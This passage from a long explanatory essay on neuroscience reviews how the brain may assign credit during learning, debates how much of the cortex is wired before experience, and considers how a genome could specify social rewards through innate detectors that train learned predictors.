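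The unresolved dispute is about how the brain calculates the third signal. Both theories allow dopamine to guide learning and describe a signal that changes as the animal learns which cues matter. Neither requires a separate error for each neuron.

### Separate signals for separate groups of synapses

The striatum uses dopamine to learn more about rewards than their average size. Harvard University's *How Brains (and AI) Use Variability in Rewards to Bolster Learning* describes an experiment in which mice learned to associate odours with water rewards that had the same average size but different variability. Many striatal neurons responded differently to these odours, and the difference shrank when the researchers eliminated dopamine. The proposed explanation is that neurons with D1 dopamine receptors learn optimistic predictions and neurons with D2 receptors learn pessimistic ones, so the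 same rise in dopamine can have different effects on different cells.

Fruit flies learn about odours in the mushroom body, where about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain represent the odours. The axons of these cells run through 15 compartments, each with its own output neurons. About 20 kinds of dopamine neuron supply the compartments, and each kind reaches only one or a few. When dopamine arrives in a compartment while a fly smells an odour, it usually weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to that compartment's output neurons. Researchers can create a memory artificially by activating the right dopamine neurons with light while a fly smells an odour.

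The signal is still broadcast, but only within a compartment. One odour can therefore become linked to several outcomes at once, and a change in one compartment need not overwrite what was learned in another. Specifying which kinds of dopamine neuron go to which compartments takes little genetic information. A table of 20 kinds and 15 compartments has 300 yes-or-no entries, which fit in 38 bytes. Growing the neurons and guiding them to their targets would take more information.

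The teaching signal is even more specific in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its main output cells, the Purkinje cells, each receive input from more than 100,000 parallel fibres, which carry information about the body and its surroundings. An adult Purkinje cell usually also has one climbing fibre, which wraps around its dendrites and fires when a movement goes wrong. In the standard account, parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before the climbing fibre fired become weaker, so the cell responds differently the next time.

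*Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* reviews evidence that the signal can also vary in size, rather than only marking an error as present or absent. In monkeys that follow a moving target with their eyes, for example, longer climbing-fibre responses lead to larger changes in a Purkinje cell's firing on the next trial.

The review also discusses a rival rule, in which a synapse weakens only if a spontaneous disturbance in the circuit comes before the climbing-fibre signal. This would be a form of trial and error, much like the random variations used by a broadcast-reward rule. According to the review, existing recordings during eye movements don't support the rival rule. Even if the standard account is right, it doesn't explain how each climbing fibre comes to carry the error that its Purkinje cell can correct. Part of the explanation must lie in the wiring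 between the senses, the source of the climbing fibres and the muscles.

### Place fields after a single event

Place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues reported that a place field can form in a single trial. They recorded from mice running on a treadmill and triggered a plateau potential, a long-lasting electrical event in a neuron's dendrites. On later laps, the neuron fired around the place where the mouse had been when the plateau potential was triggered.

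This is called behavioural-timescale plasticity. It strengthens inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after the plateau. A conventional Hebbian rule requires the two cells to be active within a small fraction of a second of each other, usually many times, so it cannot explain why the new place field appears so quickly and spans so much time.

The plateau acts as a teaching signal for the neuron in which it occurs, unlike a pulse of dopamine, which reaches many cells. The review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* lists strong input, reduced inhibition of the dendrites and neuromodulators among the conditions that help trigger a plateau, for example when an animal explores a new environment. A plateau can mark an event as worth storing without indicating whether the neuron should have been more or less active, so it isn't necessarily an error signal.

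### Different rules within one neuron

Some models of backpropagation in the cortex rely on pyramidal neurons treating input to different dendrites differently. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) found such a difference in the auditory cortex of mice that had learned to fear a sound. Responses to sound grew in the tuft, the branches nearest the surface of the brain, but not in the basal dendrites around the cell body. But measurements of whole branches can't show which synapses changed or what made them change.

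In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wright and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used imaging to track individual synapses on neurons in the motor cortex of mice over several days as the animals learned a movement. On the upper, or apical, dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they had been active together with their neighbours. On the basal dendrites, they strengthened if they had been active when the neuron itself fired. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced the changes on its basal dendrites but not those on its apical dendrites.

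The last result is the most informative because it is hard to reconcile with one Hebbian rule for the whole cell. Takaki Komiyama, the senior author, said in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns* that the discovery changes our understanding of credit assignment. It does make the explanation more complicated, but neither rule, as measured, includes an error or reward signal. The experiment shows that a neuron can use two rules at once, but not how either would selectively change the synapses responsible for a mistake.

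### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite effects

To test credit assignment directly, researchers need to know how each neuron affects success. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (a preprint, later published in *Nature*), Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) made this possible by connecting neurons to a computer. In each of six mice, they chose 8 or 10 cortical pyramidal neurons and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in the "helper" neurons rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the "opposing" neurons rotated it away. The mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds.

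As in the two-neuron example, backpropagation would send the two groups error signals of opposite sign, whereas a broadcast signal would affect both groups the same way.

The researchers measured calcium, which rises with a neuron's activity, near the cell body and far out along the apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers worked out each neuron's normal dendritic signal for a given signal near the cell body and looked for departures from it. In helper neurons, the dendritic signal was relatively strong while the pattern was moving towards the target and relatively weak while it was moving away. Opposing neurons showed the reverse. The difference appeared in all six mice and persisted among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

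Mark Harnett, the senior author, told the McGovern Institute that this was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The result is strong evidence against the idea that these cells receive only one uniform signal. The genome also can't have specified each neuron's sign, because a random number generator assigned the groups, so the mice's brains had to work out the signs from experience.

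The individual signals were noisy, however. A classifier using the dendritic signals of many neurons was only 57 percent accurate at predicting whether a trial was about to succeed, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. This abolished the opposing signals and disrupted learning, but it also made the pyramidal neurons less active overall, so something other than the loss of a teaching signal might have disrupted learning.

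Francioni and colleagues point out that their results differ from backpropagation in that the dendritic signals followed changes in the error, not the error itself. The source of these signals is also unknown. They could come from higher areas of the cortex, neuromodulators or local circuits. It is unclear, too, whether the signals change synapses or just help to control the neurons' activity from moment to moment.

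The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so the task also couldn't settle the hardest part of the problem. Backpropagation is most useful when a neuron affects the outcome through several further layers of neurons, each with its own adjustable synapses. Nobody has traced an error back through such layers in a living brain and shown that it changes the synapses in each layer as backpropagation would.

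### Learning with one adjustable layer

The brain may not need such a chain for many tasks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, points out that a three-factor rule works very well when only one layer has to learn. Every synapse onto a given output neuron needs the same error, so one signal per output neuron is enough, which avoids the noise of a shared reward signal.

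A single layer is limited in what it can learn, however. Suppose that food follows a light or a tone, but not both together. If the output neuron adds up its inputs, and each cue alone raises its activity to 1, both together raise it to 2, when it should be 0. Adding a cell that fires only when both cues are present, and connects to the output neuron with a weight of −2, corrects the output to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

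Training the extra cell would require passing an error signal back through the output layer. Byrnes's alternative is to have so many cells with random inputs that some happen to be useful, and the adjustable layer learns which ones to use. This is called pattern separation because it also makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. In the cerebellum, tiny and extremely numerous neurons called granule cells do this. Each one combines about four inputs and sends its axon, a parallel fibre, to the Purkinje cells. Kenyon cells play a similar role in the fly.

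If there are 100 possible inputs and each granule cell receives four at random, the chance that a cell receives a particular pair is (4 × 3) / (100 × 99), or 1 in 825. A layer of 10,000 cells would contain about 12 that combine the light and the tone. But the chance falls to about 1 in 40,000 for a particular set of three inputs, and to 1 in 3.9 million for a set of four. A wide random layer is therefore a good substitute for learning only when the combinations are simple. Deep networks need fewer cells for complicated combinations because they learn useful combinations in one layer and build on them in the next.

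Byrnes accepts that an extra layer that learns would probably work better in an artificial network. Evolution might still have favoured random connections, because neurons have difficulty sending errors through several layers. The argument is convincing for the cerebellum and the mushroom body, which have both the wide layer and specific teaching signals, but more speculative for the cortex. Many cortical areas have a layer rich in small granule cells, but this layer is thin or indistinct in the motor cortex, where Wright and colleagues observed synapses changing during learning. The neuron-specific signals that Francioni and colleagues found also suggest that cortical learning involves more than a random layer and a broadcast reward.

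The genome needs little information to specify random connections, because each granule cell only has to connect to about four nearby fibres. The teaching signals need more detailed wiring. The striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and cortex appear to use different learning rules, sometimes more than one in the same neuron, so the genome has to specify several rules and where each applies.

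## How much of the cortex is wired before experience?

A learning rule only adjusts existing connections, so some must be there before learning starts. Neuroscientists broadly agree that the genome lays out the regions of the cortex and the main pathways between them. They disagree about whether the connections also start with strengths that make parts of the cortex useful to the animal before it has learned anything.

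### Two accounts of the starting point

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring (which neurons connect, and how strongly), which learning then refines. He first points out that animals have little time to learn. One artificial system was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about images. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Learning without labels could draw on much more data, but a colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves hardly any time for learning of any kind.

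Some elaborate behaviour is inherited. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect inherited behaviour. A species that performs at 98 percent of its adult ability at birth would outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, if both reach the same adult level. More of its young would survive, and they could breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it raises the adult level. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

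In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, Zador estimates that humans spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do, but he thinks they learn on top of an innate scaffold. For example, rat pups form place fields the first time they explore outside the nest, although the location each cell marks depends on the surroundings. He suggests that circuits for faces and language work in a similar way.

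Byrnes holds that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up about 90 percent of the human brain's volume, learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are of no use to the animal at first and become useful only through learning. The genome can still give them an elaborate layout and different settings in different places, so they aren't blank slates. Byrnes would call it learning from scratch even if 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms. He attributes a newborn's useful behaviour to what he calls the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

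Most of Zador's examples therefore don't show which of the two accounts is right. Mice defend themselves against a looming shape overhead without training, and Byrnes agrees that this is innate, but he attributes it to a circuit in the brainstem. Spiders have no cortex. For human newborns, Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This supports Byrnes on movement but is weaker evidence about perception, because an area could process sights or sounds usefully before it had any control over muscles.

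Zador and Byrnes disagree less than it first appears, since both use the convolutional network as an example of good built-in structure. Each unit in such a network responds only to a small patch of the image and shares its weights with units elsewhere, so the network learns to recognise images much faster than a fully connected one. Zador thinks evolution would build this kind of constraint into a brain. Byrnes accepts that, but points out that programmers normally start the weights at random, so the network still learns from scratch. They still disagree about whether the cortex starts out like an untrained network with a good design or like one that has already had some training.

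### How areas get their places

The cortex grows from a sheet of dividing cells. In 1988, Pasko Rakic proposed that these cells already differ by position, and that newborn neurons carry this "protomap" as they move outwards to form the cortex. A year later, O'Leary argued in *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* that the early cortex is much more uniform. In his account, areas emerge mainly under the influence of axons from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses.

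O'Leary had good evidence that cortical areas are flexible. In newborn rats, neurons throughout the cortex send axons towards the spinal cord, but those in the visual and auditory areas later lose them. The touch cortex of rodents contains barrels, clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker, and mice bred to have extra whiskers can grow extra barrels. When researchers removed the eyes of fetal monkeys midway through gestation, the primary visual cortex was smaller, and tissue that would normally have belonged to it took on the structure and connections of the neighbouring area.

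Later experiments showed that the cortex also has an early map of its areas. *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map* (Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, 2003) reviews work on mice without the gene Gbx2. Their connections from the thalamus are disrupted, but the patterns of gene activity that mark future areas still appear.

The map depends partly on a growth factor called FGF8, which spreads backwards from a source near the front of the developing cortex. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action on Cortical COUP-TFI*, FGF8 raises the activity of the gene Sp8 and lowers that of Emx2 and COUP-TFI, two genes that promote the features of rear areas. A cell's position determines how much FGF8 it receives, and that amount influences which genes it uses.

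In 2001, Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove inserted genes into the cortex of mouse embryos in the womb and examined the mice after birth. Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the front areas and pushed the others backwards. A decoy receptor that soaks up FGF8 shifted the areas forwards. When the researchers added a new source of FGF8 at the back, some of the mice grew a second set of whisker barrels, which appeared to be a mirror image of the first.

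A simple gradient explains the reversal. Suppose touch cortex forms wherever the concentration of FGF8 is between 40 and 60 percent of its maximum. With a single source at the front, the concentration falls steadily and passes through this range once. With a second source at the back, it falls and then rises again, so it passes through the range twice, in opposite directions. The genome can therefore produce an extra area without a separate description of it. Grove said in UChicago Medicine's *A new model of cerebral cortex development* (2001) that evolution might add new cortical areas in this way.

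Gradients aren't the only influence on cortical wiring, however. Axons from the thalamus grew into the extra barrels, and preliminary results suggested that damaging a whisker removed its barrel from both maps. In mice with 80 percent less FGF8, gene activity shifted forwards but the thalamic connections were still nearly normal at birth, so other signals must help to guide those connections. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori conclude that the cortex and thalamus first form their patterns independently and then shape each other, which supports Rakic's view of the initial map and much of O'Leary's view of later development.

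Human data now show the map forming. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) describes an atlas of more than 18 million cells from the fetal cortex. Most areas blend into one another from front to back, but a sharp boundary separates the primary and secondary visual areas by week 20 of pregnancy, long before the fetus could learn from seeing. Zador and Byrnes can both accept this, because a boundary between types of neurons doesn't show whether the connections among those neurons have useful strengths.

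### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

If the auditory cortex started with connection strengths suited to sound, it should be poor at processing images. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) tested this in ferrets, which are born very early in brain development. One day after birth, the researchers cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input and removed one of the brain areas that axons from the eyes normally grow into. Some of those axons instead grew into the auditory thalamus, which then relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

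Neurons in the primary visual cortex typically respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, and the preferred angle rotates around points called pinwheel centres. When the rewired ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map of preferred angles was much less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Longer connections within the area formed about 12 clusters around each site tested, as in visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. However, the clusters were larger and less evenly spaced than in visual cortex.

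The same laboratory then tested what the animals perceived. It trained ferrets to respond to light and sound, and showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. MIT News reports that the ferrets responded as if they saw the lights rather than heard them. They could also distinguish stripes of different widths, although their vision was less sharp through the rewired pathway than through the normal one.

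*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, treats this as evidence that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, and suggests that crude surgery might explain the poorer results. Sharma and colleagues think the remaining differences reflect limits on how far input can reshape the cortex. Both explanations are possible. The experiment counts strongly against the idea that auditory cortex inherits detailed connections that work only for sound. But it doesn't rule out an inherited starting pattern useful for several senses, which is closer to what Zador proposes. He notes that the wiring of visual and auditory cortex is already quite similar, and argues that a small genome favours such general-purpose wiring.

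### Practice before the eyes open

Orientation tuning looks like a good candidate for a property set by inherited connection strengths. It arises early in development, and animals still have it when researchers keep their eyelids shut so that they never see anything. In animals that have only been able to use one eye at a time, the orientation maps for the two eyes match precisely, even though the eyes have never seen the same thing at once.

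But before the eyes can see, bursts of spontaneous activity called retinal waves sweep across the retina. At any moment, the front of a wave activates a line of neighbouring cells. A Hebbian rule would strengthen connections from those cells to a neuron that fires at the same time, so the neuron could end up responding best to lines at that angle. Closing the eyelids doesn't stop this process.

Retinal waves seem to matter, since blocking them considerably disrupts the visual cortex. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less coordinated have abnormal receptive fields (the patterns of light to which their neurons respond) and fail to follow moving stripes with their eyes. Other features depend less on the waves. For example, ocular dominance columns, patches of visual cortex that favour one eye, can develop even when the cortex has received no input from the retina since an early stage.

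Retinal waves make it hard to say whether orientation tuning is innate or learned. Zador doesn't count wiring as learned if it develops without experience of the outside world, so he can call the tuning innate. Byrnes suggests that the waves might serve as artificial sensory data for a learning algorithm, in which case the visual cortex has started learning early. The two could agree on every step of the process and still describe it differently. The process still matters for the genome, because instructions for generating waves and a rule for learning from them can be much shorter than a list of the connection strengths they produce.

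### Faces, with and without sight

Recognising faces is so important to monkeys and people that the ability could plausibly have evolved to be innate. Both species have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, in similar places across individuals. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether these patches need experience by raising three macaques without letting them see faces. Their carers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The young macaques had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play, and later joined normal social groups.

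Monkeys aren't born with face patches. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four infants, starting as early as 10 days of age. The patches normally appear over the first five or six months. Three monkeys that had never seen faces had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, while all the comparison monkeys had clear ones by 200 days. The three monkeys still had a normal map of the visual field, and their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places.

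That map may explain why face patches usually form in the same places. The map is present at birth, and parts of it respond mainly to the centre of the visual field. Monkeys tend to look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate those parts. Arcaro and colleagues propose that this is enough to determine where a face patch develops, without an inherited face template. The genome would still have to supply the map and whatever makes an infant attend to important things.

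Even attention to faces may depend on experience. Normally raised monkeys looked preferentially at faces before they had face patches, but the deprived monkeys did not. This conflicts with Zador's account, which cites earlier evidence that monkeys with no exposure to faces prefer them at first sight. The newer experiment included only three deprived animals, so it doesn't settle the question. The absence of patches also doesn't prove that nothing was there at birth. As Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge, experience might be needed to maintain face patches rather than create them. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys never fully caught up after they began seeing faces, possibly because they had missed a critical period.

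Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network with no innate knowledge of faces. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, though less specifically than usual, and could tell faces apart with no significant loss of ability. Some sensitivity to faces can therefore be a by-product of learning about other things. Finding such sensitivity in an animal that has never seen a face wouldn't prove that the genome contains a template for faces.

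In 2020, Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned the brains of people blind since birth while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced stronger responses than other objects in roughly the same area that responds to faces in sighted people, so visual experience can't be necessary for this area to specialise in humans. But the volunteers had spent their lives touching faces and talking to people, so they could have learned about faces in other ways. Long-range connections from the rest of the brain may explain why that learning occurred in the usual area.

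Brain scans of babies can't yet separate these explanations. In 2022, Kosakowski and colleagues found face-selective responses in infants two to nine months old, but even a two-month-old has already spent a lot of time looking at faces.

Reading offers a cleaner test of layout, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and evolution can hardly have produced a dedicated area for it. Yet literate adults have an area that responds to written words, in much the same place from person to person. In 2016, Saygin and colleagues reported scanning children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. A child's connections at five predicted where the reading area would later appear. Those connections can't contain knowledge of letters, so this supports the idea that existing connections determine where a new skill develops. It doesn't show that the genome alone set them up, since five-year-olds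 have had years of practice with language and vision.

### One algorithm with many settings

The case for learning from scratch also depends on how similar the parts of the cortex are. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they share a common algorithm. O'Leary lists some of the anatomical similarities. The neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, has six main layers, and each layer sends its axons to the same general kinds of target in every area. The basic types of neuron also occur throughout. Even the motor and visual areas have about the same proportion of pyramidal cells.

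There are well-known exceptions. In monkeys, a column through the primary visual cortex contains about twice as many neurons as one through neighbouring cortex. Layer thickness and long-range connections also vary from one area to another. Older parts of the cortex, such as the hippocampus, may have only three layers.

Byrnes interprets these exceptions as different settings of one algorithm, like the numbers a programmer chooses before training a neural network. He points out that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex. A programmer can similarly shrink part of a network to nothing, and the network can still learn at every stage. A sorting program can't be turned into one that solves logic problems this way, because some of the intermediate versions would be useless.

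This is a reasonable interpretation, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Byrnes could describe even the sharp boundary between visual areas in the fetal atlas as an abrupt change of setting. Almost any difference in anatomy would fit the hypothesis unless it came with evidence that two areas perform fundamentally different computations.

Byrnes argues that a uniform cortex probably learns from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, speech, planning and movement. If all its parts run similar algorithms, different inputs and training signals would explain how they come to do such different things, just as one type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or music. This is a good argument against inherited knowledge that is specific to each area, but it doesn't rule out inherited connection strengths that are the same everywhere. For example, a small ready-made circuit,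 often called the canonical microcircuit, could be repeated across the cortex. Zador cites that possibility in support of innate wiring.

Byrnes has another reason to doubt that evolution set useful connection strengths in advance. If the finest connections are random, as they appear to be among the granule cells of the cerebellum, the genome could not set the next layer's strengths to match, because which cell carries which signal isn't fixed in advance. A commenter on his work accepted this for the cerebellum but doubted that connections within the cortex are random enough. The largest recent wiring map, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, can't settle the question. It covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion synapses, and shows that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect. But the mouse was an adult that had grown up seeing,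 so the pattern could come from inheritance, learning or both.

### When does the starting point end?

The same commenter raised a more basic objection. In a computer, a programmer sets the initial weights before training begins, but the brain has no moment when setup ends and learning starts. Its initial state could be the cortex when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones disappear, at birth, or when the senses begin to send signals. Neurons are still migrating and connecting while activity changes the connections that already exist. If setup and refinement happen together, the commenter argued, which connections count as initial is a matter of taste.

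Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose someone writes a program that performs the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons. Could that program learn from scratch? His hypothesis is about the algorithm's design, so he doesn't need to identify when a biological brain switches from construction to learning.

The commenter found this conceivable and agreed that whatever evolution had put into the cortex might not be strictly necessary. But without evolution's shortcuts, the program might take longer to learn, and an animal has limited time. The answer is therefore compatible with Byrnes's claim about what a cortex-like algorithm could learn, but it leaves open how much the algorithm's sample efficiency (how much it learns from a given amount of experience) depends on inherited connection strengths.

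## How can a genome specify rewards for things it cannot name?

An animal needs signals that mark some outcomes as better than others, however much wiring it inherits. The genome can provide these signals for sugar or pain by connecting a sensor to the circuits that deliver reward. But people also want friends, status and the good opinion of others, and the body has no sensor for any of these.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described this puzzle to Patel in November 2025. He finds it easy to imagine how evolution produced a desire for food that smells good. Smells are chemicals, and the genome can specify a connection from the smell sensors to the dopamine neurons. Working out whether other people approve of you takes a large part of the brain. Neurons come to represent approval only through learning, so the genome can't specify in advance which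 neurons those will be. Yet nearly everyone cares about social standing, and Sutskever thinks such social desires evolved quickly and fairly recently.

Sutskever considered one possible answer, that the genome might attach reward to activity at fixed coordinates in the cortex, since brain regions are in much the same places from person to person. He rejected it because some children lose half of their brain to surgery and still have all the usual regions, which move to the remaining half. Coordinates would also be too coarse, because even if the region for thinking about people never moved, its location wouldn't show which of its neurons will represent a friend's approval and which a stranger's contempt.

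### Many training signals instead of one

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) argue in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that the brain uses many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the animal develops. They reason that general-purpose learning, such as predicting the next sensory input, finds the strongest patterns in the data, but some things matter to an animal far more than their share of the data suggests. Hands, for example, take up little of what a baby sees, but they reveal what other people are doing.

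The paper proposes that the genome supplies "bootstrap cost functions", rough signals that guide learning towards things it cannot name. A rule that responds to two dark dots above a horizontal line would pick out many faces, and those examples could help to train a much better face detector. Indigo buntings also learn in stages. The young birds memorise the constellations long before they leave the nest, and later use them to choose a direction for migration. Their genome has to specify what to memorise and when, but not the pattern of the stars.

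In 2025, Marblestone told Patel that AI researchers have neglected cost functions. They tend to prefer mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have put much of its complexity into the brain's cost functions. He called this a personal hunch. The 2016 paper is more balanced, arguing that even varied cost functions and good learning rules couldn't produce complex cognition without specialised architecture.

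### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Having many training signals doesn't solve Sutskever's puzzle, because each signal still needs an innate trigger. Byrnes proposes a way to connect innate triggers to learned concepts. He calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, including the cortex, the learning subsystem. Their rewards come from the steering subsystem, which is mostly innate. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains the connection with the example of a spider:

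1. A small dark shape skitters across the floor. An innate detector in the steering subsystem responds to the movement and triggers a flinch, a racing heart and a negative reward.
2. The same detector turns the eyes towards the shape and draws attention to it. The cortex is now representing the spider instead of a daydream.
3. A trainable predictor, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives signals from many cortical neurons. It learns which of them tend to be active just before a flinch.
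4. Later, someone says that there is a spider on your back. You can't see it, but the cortical neurons for "spider" become active, so the predictor responds and sets off the same reaction.

The genome has to specify the detector, the flinch and the link between the flinch circuit and the predictor. It doesn't need to specify which cortical neurons will represent spiders, because the predictor finds them.

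This is supervised learning, in which the learner finds out what the right answer was. As *The "short-term predictor"*, another of Byrnes's essays, points out, that makes it much faster than learning from a reward, which indicates only how good or bad the result was. In a simple version, the predictor adds up the activities of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then adjusts the weights:

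weight change = learning rate × (flinch − prediction) × input activity

Only one layer has to learn, so no error needs to travel back through the cortex.

Suppose the predictor has three inputs, which respond to the sight of a spider, the word "spider" and the cellar. Each input is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, all weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2.

| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Error | Sight weight | Word weight | Cellar weight |
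|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the cellar, someone says "spider" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quiet hour in the cellar | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Spider in the garden, someone says "spider" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The word alone now produces a prediction of 0.32, twice as high as the cellar does. If a reaction requires a prediction of 0.3, the word will trigger it and the cellar won't.

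In this simple version, the fear would wear off too soon, because the word's weight would fall each time someone mentioned a spider and none appeared. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem usually treats the prediction as the right answer. The error is then zero as long as the inputs stay the same, so the weights don't change. Innate circuits override the prediction when there is better evidence, for example when something skitters past, or when the body has been tense for a long time and nothing has happened. The quiet hour in the cellar would be an override of the second kind.

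Byrnes illustrates the theory with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt calm, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. One anecdote can't confirm a theory of the brain, as Byrnes more or less admits, but it shows what the theory predicts.

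The same arrangement can sustain a desire. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmth on the way. In Byrnes's account, a predictor has learned that warmth follows the thought of fetching the sweater, and the steering subsystem accepts this positive prediction until the sweater is on. A learned idea can therefore motivate a person even though the only innate reward involved is for warmth.

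A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the predictor would learn to fear everything the cortex was representing when the spider appeared, including the person standing nearby. Byrnes replied that attention shifts roughly ten times a second, and that the innate detector keeps it mostly on the spider while the predictor learns. Without a mechanism like this, the predictor would need many more encounters to separate the spider from its surroundings, as the table suggests for the cellar.

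### A second set of senses

The innate spider detector can't be part of the visual cortex if the visual cortex learns from scratch. Some cortical neurons may come to respond to small skittering shapes, but they will be different neurons in different people, so the genome can't connect them to a flinch in advance. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own way to process what the eyes see.

The brain appears to have a built-in visual detector in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives signals directly from the eyes. Marblestone told Patel that this area has an innate ability to detect faces and threats. Byrnes assigns similar roles to the inferior colliculus for sound and to a cluster of neurons in the lower brainstem for taste. He isn't certain that the superior colliculus does all the visual calculations, since some may happen in a neighbouring structure.

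Innate detectors can be very simple. Marblestone and colleagues mention the circuitry in the frog's retina that works as a "bug detector". A similar spider detector in humans would react to centipedes and harmless spiders and miss a venomous spider that kept still. The detector doesn't have to be accurate, because the predictor can use the cortex's much better model of what a spider is.

### Learning about hands from things that move

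A computer model shows how much a program can learn from a crude detector. In *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) wanted a program to learn to recognise hands from unlabelled video. They gave it one built-in cue, the "mover" event, in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary patch and makes it move or change. The program can detect this without recognising any objects, and in everyday life the moving patch is often a hand.

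*Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018) compares the mover rule with several other cues. One test video showed people walking around and moving objects on a table for about ten minutes. The mover rule picked out 2,883 patches, 64 percent of them hands. In a three-minute video of people moving about without handling anything, it picked out none. Hands made up only 17 percent of the fastest-moving points chosen from a mixture of the two videos, and less than 1 percent of the most visually striking parts of the first video.

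At one setting, a detector trained on the mover patches found only 2 percent of the hands, mostly ones grasping something, though 97 percent of its detections were correct. The program improved by following detected hands for up to two seconds, which supplied pictures of them in other positions. It also learned where hands tend to be relative to the face and shoulders. It could then use a familiar arm position to find hands with an unfamiliar appearance, and use those hands to learn new arm positions.

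The new detectors use appearance and context, which the mover rule ignores, so they can succeed where it fails and then correct each other. This answers an objection that Marblestone and colleagues raise themselves, which is how a crude detector can train a better one if a learner is only as good as its training data.

The model of Ullman and colleagues also learned to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the program stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the object. Slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describe a test that used 700 images of eight people and had the program judge people it had not trained on. Its accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions.

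The program relied on a ready-made face detector, and its videos showed people picking things up, which helped it. The results show that a rule short enough for a genome to specify could start a child learning about hands and gaze, but they don't show that babies use this rule.

### From fear to friendship

Unlike spiders, status has no typical appearance or way of moving. Byrnes's explanation of social desires starts with innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and eye contact. Any of these can switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that marks the current thought as being about another person. A predictor then learns to switch on the same signal when the person is absent.

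Another predictor learns from someone's own experience which cortical activity accompanies pleasure. Byrnes proposes that when the signal for another person comes on, attention to one's own body drops for a fraction of a second. The cortex's representation of feelings then settles on whatever fits the other person, so the predictor's output reflects how that person seems to feel. The steering subsystem could turn this into a reward:

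reward = importance of the encounter × friend or enemy × the other person's apparent pleasure

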